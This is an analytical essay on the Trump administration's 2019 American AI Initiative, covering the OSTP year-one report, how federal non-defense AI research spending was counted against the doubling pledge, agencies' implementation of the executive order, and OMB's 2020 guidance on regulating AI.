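# The American AI Initiative's Year-One Report and the First National AI Research Institutes

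## What the 2019 order asked for and what the 2020 report claimed

Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative, his first administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence, on February 11, 2019, by signing *Executive Order 13859* (White House, 2019), "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* (O'Brien, 2019) contrasted the signing with the large sums that China and other countries had already pledged. On February 26, 2020, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its year-one report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). Six months later, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most university research in computer science, and partner agencies announced the first seven National AI Research Institutes. Officials made large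 claims on both occasions, and most of them can be checked against dated records.

### The order, the agencies and the budget

Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) defines an executive order as a directive to officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action. A president can use one to set deadlines and tell agencies what to consider. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the last section of the 2019 order makes agencies' actions "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order also states that nobody can go to court to enforce it. An agency head who missed a deadline risked little more than disapproval from the White House. The section on research money contains no figure. It told agency heads to consider AI a research priority, as appropriate to their missions, and to budget an amount appropriate to that priority.

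Several bodies helped carry out the order. OSTP, which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and issues binding guidance to agencies. NITRD, the interagency program on networking and information technology research, collects and publishes figures on agencies' AI research spending.

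In the summer, OMB and OSTP send agencies a joint memo on research priorities for a fiscal year that starts more than a year later (fiscal year 2020 began on October 1, 2019). Agencies draft their research budgets, OMB reviews, revises and approves them, and the president sends the result to Congress around early February (American Geosciences Institute, 2018). This is the requested figure. Congress then decides how much to appropriate, which is the enacted figure, and agencies later report what they actually spent. NITRD's supplement for fiscal 2020 put actual spending for 2018 beside an estimate for 2019 and a request for 2020 (Federal Budget IQ, 2019). The stages can overlap. When the White House (2018) published the research chapter of its 2019 budget, Congress had still not passed appropriations for 2018, so the White House had to calculate its own baseline.

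Michael Kratsios, the United States chief technology officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, signed the opening letter of the year-one report. The report does not name Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist who directed OSTP when it came out.

### Six objectives, six chapters

The order has six objectives and the report has six chapters, which makes it easy to assume that they match. They only partly do.

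| In the 2019 order | In the year-one report |
|---|---|
| Objective: sustained investment in AI research | Chapter 1, on research and development |
| Objective: access to federal data, models and computing | Chapter 2, on AI resources |
| Objective: fewer barriers to the use of AI | Chapter 3, on barriers to innovation |
| Objective: technical standards | A section within chapter 3 |
| Objective: training researchers and users | Chapter 4, on the workforce |
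| Objective: an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI | No chapter |
| Guiding principle: an international environment that favors American AI | Chapter 5, on international work |
| No objective on the government's own use of AI | Chapter 6, on government services |

Chapter 6 had the least basis in the order. OSTP opened it by quoting a background sentence from the order about AI affecting the missions of nearly all agencies. The order's other relevant line calls for a committee of senior officials to lend expertise on modernizing federal technology.

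The report's more important omission is the plan to protect American AI from strategic competitors and adversaries. Trump gave his national security adviser 120 days, until June 11, 2019, to organize and deliver it, and a White House fact sheet issued on the day of the signing listed protection among the order's highlights. A year later, OSTP opened the report's international chapter with the order's words about supporting American research and opening markets, but left out the rest of the sentence, about keeping critical technology out of adversaries' hands. The executive summary does mention protecting the country's technological advantage, but attaches no action to it. The omission may be innocent, since the order allowed officials to classify the entire plan. But OSTP could probably have confirmed that the president had received a plan without revealing anything sensitive, and it did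 not.

### What OSTP counted as achievements

OSTP opened the research chapter with the president's request for a path to doubling non-defense AI research spending by 2022 and the first agency-by-agency count of that spending. It also cited a June 2019 update of the federal AI research plan and a November 2019 progress report on federally funded work.

The main item on data and computing was the Federal Data Strategy, a framework for how agencies manage and share data. OSTP also cited a July 2019 notice asking the public which federal datasets and models should be improved or made easier to access, and a few projects. NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were studying privacy techniques that would let researchers use a highway dataset remotely. The Department of Energy had opened its largest supercomputers to a partnership with the National Cancer Institute.

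The main item in the chapter on barriers was a set of draft principles for regulating AI, followed by a plan from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the federal role in technical standards. The international chapter was based on AI principles that the United States and more than 40 other countries endorsed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. On government services, OSTP cited a new AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and a September 2019 summit with more than 175 participants.

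The workforce chapter is the weakest. Its evidence for AI training is a list of more than forty fellowship and education programs, including a marine policy fellowship, and nearly all of them already existed. OSTP gave no number of AI students and no dollar amount for any of the programs. In the executive summary, OSTP also overstated the order, writing that Trump had directed all federal agencies to prioritize AI-related apprenticeships and job training. The instruction applied to agencies that give educational grants, which were to "consider AI as a priority area" within existing fellowship and service programs. The workforce chapter describes this instruction almost correctly.

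Most of the items OSTP listed across all six chapters were documents, such as plans, strategies, draft guidance, a spending count and requests for public comment. OSTP also listed two White House summits and budget figures for fiscal 2021, which were requests Congress had not yet acted on. Fewer items were organizations or programs getting started, including the Center of Excellence, an AI office at the Department of Energy, an AI institute at the Department of Veterans Affairs and NSF's institutes program, which had not yet announced an award.

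The 2020 report contains few real-world results. OSTP mentioned agencies using AI to process satellite imagery and improve nautical charts, without saying how much better or cheaper the work had become. It reported that over 400 companies had pledged more than fourteen million training opportunities, but that count does not show how many workers were trained. A General Services Administration tool for predicting regulatory compliance seems to have made no progress. A May 2018 White House fact sheet described it as scheduled for production that year, but in February 2020 OSTP wrote that the agency was piloting what looks like the same tool.

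In OSTP's defense, a year is very short for research policy, and it would be odd to expect a research grant from 2019 to have changed anything by February 2020. The order mostly called for documents, with deadlines between 90 and 180 days, so producing them counts as doing what the president asked. But OSTP also wrote that the quality and impact of research investments may matter more than the dollar total, and then gave illustrative examples instead of a measure of impact.

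### Achievements older than the order

OSTP introduced the report's timeline as a summary of "impactful outcomes from the Initiative thus far", but two of the entries predate the order, which Trump signed in February 2019. They are a White House summit on AI for industry, held in May 2018, and a research-priorities memo from July 2018. Elsewhere in the introduction, OSTP correctly described the summit as a source of ideas for the strategy. A third entry, the Defense Department's AI strategy, came out the day after the signing, so the department must have written it beforehand.

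The boxes of examples go back further. All four dated measures in the box on workers' skills precede the order:

- an apprenticeship order from June 2017
- a memorandum on science and computing education from September 2017
- the creation of a national council on workers in July 2018
- a science education plan from December 2018

In the chapter on barriers, OSTP listed an October 2017 memorandum on drone testing and the Food and Drug Administration's April 2018 approval of a device that uses AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The device is about the clearest case in the report of AI reaching the public, but its approval came ten months before the order. The international chapter includes a 2017 science agreement with the United Kingdom and a 2018 joint statement with France. The White House had already claimed credit for the device, the drone memorandum, the two 2017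 workforce measures and both international agreements in its May 2018 fact sheet.

Some of the newer items also began before the order. The Federal Data Strategy grew out of the President's Management Agenda of March 2018, according to the White House's AI website. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) refers to the order when it introduces the updated research plan, but the administration had told officials in August 2018 to start the update.

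OSTP printed the dates, and a reader could fairly take the boxes as background on the administration's wider AI policy. But the executive summary describes the report as covering progress "since the signing of the Executive Order". By that standard, only the items the order specifically called for count, chiefly the NIST standards plan, the draft regulatory principles, the public notice on data and the new reporting of AI research spending. Those are real results, and the order plausibly caused them.

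### Was Trump the first president to make AI a research priority?

Kratsios and Parker wrote in their letter that Trump "made history" in 2017 as the first president to name AI an administration research priority. The research priorities memo issued that year, *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017), does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It does list six emerging technologies in alphabetical order, including "autonomous systems", gene editing, "machine learning" and quantum computing. Kratsios signed the memo with Mick Mulvaney, then the director of OMB.

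The White House made a more careful version of this claim in its May 2018 fact sheet, which applied "first in history" to the fiscal 2019 budget request, sent to Congress in February 2018. That request included a passage on investing in fundamental AI research. By July 2018, AI was in the heading of a research priority. *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2018) set out eight priority areas, and ASME's *White House Establishes FY2020 Research and Development Priorities* (2018) lists one of them as American leadership in AI, quantum information sciences and strategic computing. The best support for the 2017 date is the National Security Strategy of that December, which, according to the fact sheet, singled out AI's importance to the military. But that is a security document, and agencies do not build research budgets from it.

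In October 2016, the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which set seven strategies for federally funded AI research. They covered areas such as long-term investment, safety, ethics, shared datasets and the research workforce. The first strategy was to "prioritize investments in the next generation of AI" so that the country would remain a world leader. Parker, then at NSF, co-chaired the task force that developed the plan. The Select Committee on AI updated the plan in 2019, keeping all seven strategies and adding an eighth on partnerships with industry, universities and allies. OSTP described this update in the year-one report, a few pages after the letter.

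The officials can answer that setting priorities within AI research is different from ranking AI among the government's research priorities as a whole. Obama's budget papers support them on the second point. Holdren (2015), in *Multi-Agency Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2017 Budget*, asked agencies to favor robotics, big data and high-performance computing, and never mentioned AI by name. The budget that followed had a similar emphasis. The White House's *Research and Development* chapter for fiscal 2017 requested $200 million for research on autonomous vehicles and stressed big data.

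I can find no single standard for what counts as naming AI under which both the president and the year in the claim are correct. If including "machine learning" in a list was enough in August 2017, then a whole federal plan for AI research was surely enough in October 2016, and Obama was first. If only a budget document containing the words "artificial intelligence" counts, Trump has the better case, but the date is February 2018.

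An administration can also name a priority without funding it. When the 2017 memo came out, policy experts told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the White House's earlier budget proposals did not reflect the memo's goals. The 2019 request, which was behind the "first in history" claim, proposed raising total research and development by $2.8 billion under the older accounting definitions. In the same chapter, the White House reported an $18.1 billion increase for defense research, which leaves a proposed cut of about $15 billion for all other research and development.

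### How readers took the report in 2020

Most coverage only summarized the report. AIhub's *USA releases American AI initiative annual report* (2020) repeated the executive summary's six-point synopsis. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted the letter and listed highlights. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020) reprinted the White House announcement, including its repeated "first-ever" claims. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 18 uses of the word "privacy" in 36 pages and otherwise summarized the contents.

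The law firms wrote longer summaries with small errors, some of which favored the administration. Akin Gump's *American AI Initiative Year One Report Reinforces White House's Commitment to AI* (2020) states that Trump's proposed 2021 budget would double non-defense AI research spending, but OSTP had described the request as a step toward doubling it a year later. In June, lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, that the administration had directed agencies to increase their AI research budgets, though the order called only for an "appropriate" amount. They also inferred that the administration planned to avoid regulating AI and rely on voluntary frameworks. None of the law firms or trade publications compared the dates of the achievements with the date of the order.

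Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division that funds much of the country's academic AI research, sent the report to researchers with a short note, *American AI Initiative Year One Report Released*. He told them that many of the milestones reflected work his division had supported, and thanked them for it. NSF grants usually run for several years, so a good part of that work had probably begun before the American AI Initiative existed.

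## How AI research spending was counted and whether it doubled

OSTP correctly claimed to have produced the first agency-by-agency count of AI research spending, although the Obama White House had published a total in 2016. Whether non-defense AI research spending doubled by fiscal 2022, as Trump had pledged, depends on whether one counts what Congress budgeted or what agencies spent. The enacted budget for that year was 78% above the baseline the White House had chosen, while actual spending was probably close to the target.

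### How the count works

Each agency reviews its own research programs and reports dollar amounts to NITRD under a standard list of subjects, such as robotics, cybersecurity or large-scale data management. NITRD added AI to the list for fiscal 2020, in response to the 2019 order, and gave agencies guidance on what to count as AI.

NITRD's total for AI combines core AI, which is the money agencies report under the AI heading, and cross-cutting AI, which is the money they report for AI-related work under other headings. For the fiscal 2021 request, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* shows $912 million of core AI and $590.5 million of cross-cutting AI, for a total of $1,502.5 million.

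Research on general methods for machine vision is core AI, and research on robots is cross-cutting. NITRD's examples also include cases that are harder to classify. A brain-inspired chip counts as core if its designers optimized it for neural networks, but general work on brain-inspired computing is cross-cutting. Studying how an attacker could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals is core, while broader cybersecurity research that involves AI is cross-cutting.

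Agencies differed in how they divided their AI research spending between core and cross-cutting work. In fiscal 2020, the Department of Agriculture reported all $128.9 million of its AI research as core, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported $112.3 million as core and another $212.1 million as cross-cutting, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). Excluding cross-cutting spending would omit most of NIH's AI research, but including it makes the total depend heavily on what officials choose to label as AI.

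The "non-defense" total leaves out the Defense Department but includes $40 million from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

Before fiscal 2020, NITRD had no AI heading. An agency might have reported a machine learning project under data management or human-computer interaction, or might not have identified it as AI. When NITRD added the heading, it also rewrote the one for human-computer interaction to remove the overlap. NITRD warns that AI totals reported under the new rules are comparable only with each other, so a chart that runs a single line from the Obama years to 2021 would mix two different measures.

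### Was it the first government-wide figure?

Kratsios described the 2019 budget supplement as the government's first agency-by-agency look at non-defense AI spending, according to Federal News Network. The claim seems correct with all of those qualifiers.

In October 2016, the Obama White House reported that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015. That total covered the whole government and could include unclassified research at the Defense Department, since it excluded only classified work. But it was not broken down by agency, so readers could not see how much NSF or NIH had spent or compare each agency's spending with the next year's. The 2019 supplement improved the government's reporting on AI research by making both possible.

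The 2016 number also casts doubt on a 2019 Federal News Network report that the new figure, nearly a billion dollars, was nearly double what the government had spent three years earlier. The new figure was slightly lower than the Obama total. The report and the Obama total could both be right only if civilian agencies spent about $500 million in 2016 and defense made up more than half of the older total. That is possible, but defense was only 27% of the combined total for fiscal 2021, the first year for which NITRD's tables include defense in full. A change in what counted as AI is at least as likely an explanation. Neither comparison is good evidence of what happened to AI research between 2016 and 2019.

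### Doubling from which number?

On August 14, 2020, OSTP announced that the administration was on track to double AI research spending by fiscal 2022. The announcement, which AIwire reprinted as *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020), gave the president's fiscal 2020 request of $973.5 million as the baseline, so the target was $1,947 million.

The same announcement put the enacted amount for fiscal 2020 at $1,118 million and the fiscal 2021 request at $1,503 million. NITRD reported that the new request was 54.3% higher than the previous request, but only 34.4% higher than the amount Congress had provided.

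Agencies later raised the fiscal 2020 figure again, and in December 2021 the National Science and Technology Council reported it as $1,426 million. This is probably actual spending, because it is labeled that way in both the table's heading and the introduction and is well above the earlier enacted estimate, although a footnote labels it as enacted.

The choice among these three figures for a single year makes a large difference:

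| Fiscal 2020 baseline | Amount (millions) | Amount needed to double it | How far the fiscal 2022 enacted budget exceeded the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | $973.5 | $1,947 | 78% |
| Enacted, as estimated in August 2020 | $1,118 | $2,236 | 55% |
| Actual, as reported in December 2021 | $1,426 | $2,852 | 21% |

The White House chose the lowest baseline, the president's fiscal 2020 request, and OSTP disclosed this baseline in a note under its table. The choice is defensible because a president controls only the request, and comparing one request with the next is a fair way to measure how a president's priorities have changed. But the 2020 request was a strange starting point for a pledge about support for research, because in the same budget Trump had proposed cutting NSF, the largest civilian funder of AI research, by about 12%. Congress refused, which is probably part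 of the reason enacted AI spending exceeded the request. Using the request as the baseline counts that extra money as progress toward the president's goal.

### What agencies actually spent

By the time fiscal 2022 began, Joe Biden was president, and the request for that year was his. The supplements give these figures for non-defense AI research, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Actual |
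|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 | 1,118 | 1,426.0 |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | 1,753.7 |
| 2022 | 1,670.2 | 1,728.2 | see below |

Enacted funding fell about $219 million short of the target. Biden had not requested enough to reach it, and his fiscal 2023 request of $1,844.2 million was also too low.

Actual spending for fiscal 2022 is harder to judge because the count had changed. The Defense Department had previously kept its core AI spending out of the public tables, and it began reporting that spending in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022). Spending therefore did not triple, even though the total NITRD reports, $2,914.1 million, is about three times the baseline. The supplement gives an enacted total for fiscal 2022 of $2,550.3 million. Subtracting $822.1 million for the military services, DARPA (the Defense Department's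 advanced research agency) and the department's other offices leaves the $1,728.2 million in the table.

Actual spending for the year, including defense, was 14% above the enacted total. If defense and civilian agencies both exceeded their enacted amounts by that percentage, civilian agencies spent about $1,975 million and just passed the target. If defense exceeded its enacted amount by more than 18%, civilian agencies fell short. The pledge could plausibly have been narrowly met or narrowly missed, so it would be wrong to call it a clear failure or an achievement on the scale of the $2.9 billion figure.

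The actual figures also have a weakness. Congress gives NSF or NIH a budget without setting a sum for AI research, and the agency decides what to fund, often one grant at a time. An agency's AI total can therefore rise after Congress has set the budget, either because the agency funded more AI projects or because it counted more of its projects as AI.

NIH's reported AI spending for fiscal 2021 rose from $333.6 million in the 2021 supplement to $525.3 million in the 2022 supplement. That $191.7 million increase equals almost 90% of the net rise in the non-defense total between the two documents. NIH's spending on all computing research, including AI, rose by only $146.3 million in the same revision. At least $45 million of the extra AI money must therefore have been money that NIH was already reporting as computing research and had either moved to AI projects or relabeled. Relabeling could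 be legitimate, since more medical research was starting to use machine learning, but it would not add new money for AI.

The 2021 supplement listed $17.9 million for AI research at the Department of Veterans Affairs in fiscal 2021. The next year's supplement left the department out of the AI table and put its money under communication networks, apparently through a clerical mistake. The amount is too small to affect the overall result, but spending may have been only a few tens of millions of dollars from the target, so several mistakes of this size could matter together.

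Most of the increase came before Biden's first budget. Actual spending in fiscal 2021, the last year for which Trump signed the appropriations, was 80% above the baseline. But spending was already 46% above the baseline in fiscal 2020, the year the baseline was meant to represent. Actual spending grew 23% from 2020 to 2021, and the revision at NIH accounts for a good part of that. I think federal AI research did grow substantially in these years, but the pledge made the growth look faster than it was.

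### The 2021 request and NSF

In his fiscal 2021 budget request, Trump proposed increasing NSF's AI funding by more than 70% while cutting the agency's total budget by about 6.5%, from $8.28 billion to $7.74 billion. Because AI would have taken a larger share of a smaller budget, the rest of NSF's research would have been cut by much more than 6.5%.

Groups representing universities and scientists objected to paying for AI in this way. Their argument was good even for someone who cared only about AI, since AI research draws on mathematics, statistics, neuroscience and other parts of computer science, all of which NSF funds. The administration argued that a limited budget requires choices, and that falling behind other countries would do the most harm in AI and quantum computing.

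Congress rejected the cut and gave NSF about $8.49 billion, 2.5% more than the year before. Members of both parties objected to the president's request, and some wanted much larger increases. In January 2020, Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House science committee, introduced a bill to roughly double federal basic research funding over ten years. In May, Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, proposed $100 billion over five years for a technology arm of NSF, with AI among its priorities.

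NSF's AI spending rose by far less than 70%. The enacted estimate for fiscal 2021 was $582 million, slightly below the $592.4 million for fiscal 2020, because a $52.6 million drop in cross-cutting AI research outweighed a $42.2 million increase in core AI research. Actual spending, reported later, was higher at $673.6 million, about 14% more than in fiscal 2020.

### How much outside experts wanted

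Even doubled, federal AI research spending would have been small compared with what outside groups recommended. In October 2019, the directors of Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI called for at least $120 billion over ten years. That sum also covered education, data, computing and money for startups, so it is not directly comparable with NITRD's total. In December 2019, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended raising federal AI research spending to $25 billion a year by 2025.

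The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That schedule implied $2 billion in fiscal 2022, almost exactly the administration's target. But the administration treated $2 billion as the goal, while the commission wanted spending to keep doubling after that.

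Administration officials replied that government should not be the main driver of innovation. They argued that the United States led in AI because companies, universities and federal laboratories each did part of the work, and that copying the state-directed spending of a country like China would be a mistake. This is a reasonable objection to judging American AI by the federal budget alone. The commission's plan also had a practical problem, because doubling spending every year for several years would have required research groups, reviewers and graduate programs to grow faster than most fields could without funding a lot of weak work.

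But the officials' argument does not explain the proposed cut to NSF. If companies already pay for research that leads to products, the case for public money is strongest in basic research and training, which make up most of what NSF funds. Companies have less reason to invest in these because competitors also benefit. The argument therefore supports protecting NSF, even with a federal AI budget well below $32 billion.

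### Federal AI research spending since then

The more recent totals all include defense, so they cannot be compared with the doubling target. Agencies spent $3,121.9 million on AI research in fiscal 2023, according to NITRD. Congress enacted $2,977.5 million for fiscal 2024, and Biden requested $3,316.1 million for fiscal 2025. None of these amounts represents growth close to what the commission or the Center for a New American Security wanted.

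AI research spending has also shifted toward medicine. Federal Budget IQ calculated in *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* that NIH accounted for about $1.12 billion of the fiscal 2025 request, a third of the total. More than 70% of the NIH money was cross-cutting, so the government's total depends even more on how NIH labels its projects.

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Kratsios now directs OSTP. The administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), about 16% less than Biden had requested a year earlier and about 10% less than agencies spent in fiscal 2023. The council describes the money as "targeted" and as complementing industry investment. Officials made much the same argument in 2020, when the budget was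 growing.

The supplement came out in May 2026, more than seven months into the fiscal year it covers and a year after Trump sent the request to Congress. Congress had already set NSF's budget in January. The administration had asked for about $3.9 billion, a cut of more than half, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

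## How far agencies carried out the order

By November 2022, agencies had verifiably carried out 9 of the 23 instructions in the 2019 order, including the annual count of research spending. They had clearly failed to carry out one, which required regulators to publish Agency AI Plans listing their powers over AI and how they intended to use them. Public records didn't contain enough information to judge the other 13.

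### The Stanford count

These figures come from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), the main independent study of how far agencies carried out the order. The three Stanford researchers first released their findings in a December 2022 Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*. They examined the 2019 order, a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They read each text line by line to identify every instruction to an official or agency, then searched public sources in October and November 2022 for signs that someone had acted on it.

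The researchers counted an instruction with a deadline as implemented if the agency did the work, even if late. They counted one without a deadline as implemented if public information strongly suggested that agencies were following it. Where agencies had published nothing clear, the researchers usually recorded the result as unknown.

| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
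|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 1 (4%) |
| December 2020 order | 16 | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 2 (13%) |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| All three | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These numbers follow the paper's appendices because its summary table swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings, making it look as if agencies had implemented 4% of the 2019 order. The main text also gives the overall total as 11, although the individual results add up to 12. The study's headline claim that fewer than 40% of the requirements could be verified is true but understates the shortfall, since the overall rate was 27%.

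The researchers could not determine whether agencies had carried out many of the 2019 order's instructions, which limits what the study can prove. If agencies had carried out all of these instructions without publicizing it, they would have completed 96% of the order. Many of the instructions told agencies to consider something or pursue an objective, which they could do without leaving a public record. The detailed results also list as unknown the plan to protect American AI from adversaries, which officials may have classified, although the researchers elsewhere cite a national security memorandum required by the order as an example of something not done.

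The study is more useful on the 11 instructions with deadlines. It found that agencies had carried out five, at least three of them late. Whether they had carried out another five was unknown, and the eleventh concerned the Agency AI Plans.

### From draft principles to Agency AI Plans

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 180 days, until August 2019, to issue guidance on how agencies should regulate AI. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first, but its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) did not appear until January 13, 2020, five months after the final version was due.

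Six weeks later, OSTP listed the draft among the initiative's achievements. In their letter, Kratsios and Parker called it the "first-ever AI regulatory document" without saying that it was a draft, though the executive summary did. In the chapter on barriers, OSTP described what the guidance would do once OMB finished it, but did not mention the missed deadline.

Russell Vought, then OMB's director, signed the final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), on November 17, 2020, about 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. He gave agencies until May 17, 2021, to send OMB their plans and post them online. As the law firm Wiley noted in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, this pushed the planning into the next administration. Had OMB met its deadline, the plans would have been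 due in early February 2020, and OSTP could have reported on them in the year-one report instead of on a draft of the guidance.

Each plan had to cover five subjects:

- the laws that let the agency regulate AI
- the information on AI that it collected from the companies it regulated
- the most important uses of AI within its authority
- existing rules that got in the way of AI
- any new rules it was considering

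By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only 5 of 41 agencies: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs; the Environmental Protection Agency; and the Agency for International Development.

The figure of 41 agencies is an estimate because the leaders of a White House committee chose which agencies the order applied to and never published a list. The researchers asked a committee member for one and got no answer. Their list includes OMB and OSTP, which probably did not need to write plans for regulating AI. But the result is hardly better among the 15 cabinet departments, three of which had published plans. The Transportation Department, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, had not published one, although OSTP had cited the department's work on automated vehicles and drones as an example of regulatory progress.

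Some agencies may have sent plans to OMB without posting them publicly, but Vought had told them to do both, so they still would not have fully complied.

The five published plans differ a lot in substance. The health department listed 11 laws that gave it direct or indirect authority over AI, 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department answered "None" to every question. Only the health department named any law that let it regulate AI or any rule it was planning.

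Lawrence and colleagues doubt that all five agencies made a real effort to identify their powers, and the Energy Department's answers do look careless. But a short plan could be accurate if an agency mostly funds or uses AI and does not regulate it. The researchers were also inconsistent, since they praised the Agency for International Development for its transparency when its plan was nearly as empty. The health department's plan probably came more from work already under way than from the order. The department's Food and Drug Administration had proposed a framework for AI medical devices in April 2019, and the department had been writing its own AI strategy.

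The Trump and Biden administrations share the blame. Trump's OMB issued the guidance so late that his own appointees never had to follow it, and under Biden, most agencies still hadn't posted a plan 18 months after the deadline.

### What OMB told regulators about risk

The memorandum covers AI developed or used outside the federal government. It focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Most of its ten principles restate ordinary good practice for regulators, such as consulting the public, using sound evidence and weighing costs against benefits, but its instructions on risk are more distinctive.

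Vought told regulators to compare the risk from an AI system with the risk from whatever it would replace. If the system lowers the overall risk, the rules should presumably allow it. By this reasoning, a regulator should permit a driving system that crashes less often than human drivers. Regulators did not have to prevent every foreseeable harm, and they had to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard.

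Agencies were supposed to match their response to the risk. For low-risk uses, they could rely on disclosure or consumer education, or choose not to regulate. For high-risk uses, they were supposed to consider the effect on individuals, whether backup systems existed, and how people would detect and correct a failure. Vought also encouraged agencies to consider waivers, pilot programs and voluntary industry standards as alternatives to new rules.

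A technical appendix includes a warning that an AI system's pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from what people intended, with unintended consequences for safety, security and civil rights. AI researchers call this the alignment problem. Vought wrote that existing ways of managing risk were still relevant but might not be enough. For high-risk systems, he suggested that agencies consider what methods were available to control a system's capabilities when it failed. He did not say which systems counted as high-risk or what tests they should pass.

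OSTP had been blunter in the year-one report, writing that it was "not prudent for regulatory agencies to regulate against imagined harms". It argued that refusing to use AI because of possible harms could deprive people of large benefits, and that many existing laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, apply whether or not an employer uses AI. It also said that some old rules block new technology by accident, such as regulations that assume every car has a human driver, and that the best answer to authoritarian uses of AI was for the United States and its partners to stay ahead in developing it.

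These are good arguments against hasty rules, but "imagined" is a poor word for harms that have not happened yet. In the same report, OSTP wrote that many AI systems lacked transparency and reasonable guarantees of safety, security and robustness because researchers had not solved the technical problems. It called for research on explaining AI outputs and on testing and verifying how systems perform. It also cited an NSF institute theme on trustworthy AI and an Energy Department project on defending the power grid. If developers cannot yet guarantee that a system is safe, a regulator has reason to prepare for failures that nobody has seen. Vought was more careful than OSTP in his final text, where he reminded agencies that some risks would be unknown when they made their decisions.

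Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a detailed critique published three weeks after the memorandum, praised OMB for matching regulation to the level of risk and for leaving the details to each sector's regulator. But it objected that OMB had said much more about the benefits of AI than about discrimination, corporate surveillance and the loss of power by consumers and workers. It also argued that the ten principles would be a checklist for agencies to complete before writing any rule, when medical devices, hiring software and automated vehicles already needed new rules. It warned that OMB's small regulatory review office might not have the expertise to judge AI rules.

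The checklist objection is only partly right. A 1993 executive order already required agencies to weigh costs and benefits before regulating, and it is hardly radical to ask an agency to decide that a rule is necessary before writing it. OMB added an instruction to assess how a rule would affect AI innovation and growth, but gave no equally firm instruction to assess what would happen without the rule. This tilted the process against regulation, though it is hard to tell how much difference it made. Most agencies never published a plan, although Brookings thought the plans might be the memorandum's most valuable contribution.

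### Standards, data and computing

The order's other dated instructions had mixed results.

| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the public which federal data and models to improve | May 2019 | July 2019 |
| Plan the federal role in AI standards | August 2019 | August 2019 |
| Issue guidance on regulating AI | August 2019 | November 2020 |
| Recommend better uses of cloud computing for AI research | August 2019 | November 2020 |
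| Publish Agency AI Plans | May 2021 | 5 of 41 agencies by November 2022 |

The standards plan is the clearest success. NIST finished it on time on August 9, 2019, after consulting companies and the public. Technical standards set out, for example, how to measure whether an AI system is accurate or secure. Private groups write most of them in the United States, and NIST proposed that agencies do research to support that work, take part in it and buy products that meet the resulting standards. Vought later told agencies to follow the plan and to prefer voluntary standards to ones the government had written.

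NIST had advantages over OMB and the regulators. The order required it to write one document, on a subject it already specialized in, whereas the Agency AI Plans required action from dozens of agencies, many of which could not have been sure that the instruction applied to them.

OMB took the first step on data about two months late, when it published a notice asking which datasets to improve. In the year-one report, OSTP wrote that many efforts were under way to act on the replies, and it listed obstacles such as poor data quality, privacy and intellectual property. It named no dataset that an agency had opened or improved as a result. Nearly three years later, Lawrence and colleagues still could not tell whether agencies had taken the later steps, which were meant to make federal data and source code easier for AI researchers to find and use.

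The public version of the cloud computing report came out more than a year late. It was already overdue when the year-one report was published, but OSTP wrote only that agencies were "identifying ways" to use cloud computing better. OSTP also gave two concrete examples of progress. NSF had funded an organization to help academic computer scientists get access to commercial cloud services, and NIH was working with cloud companies to make its data easier to use.

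The Stanford researchers were sometimes generous in judging what agencies had implemented. For example, they counted the instruction to give AI projects priority on federal supercomputers as implemented, apparently because a government website listed six computing resources for AI researchers. The list shows that the computers were available, but not that AI projects got more time on them than before.

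### Did the United States lead the OECD's work on AI principles?

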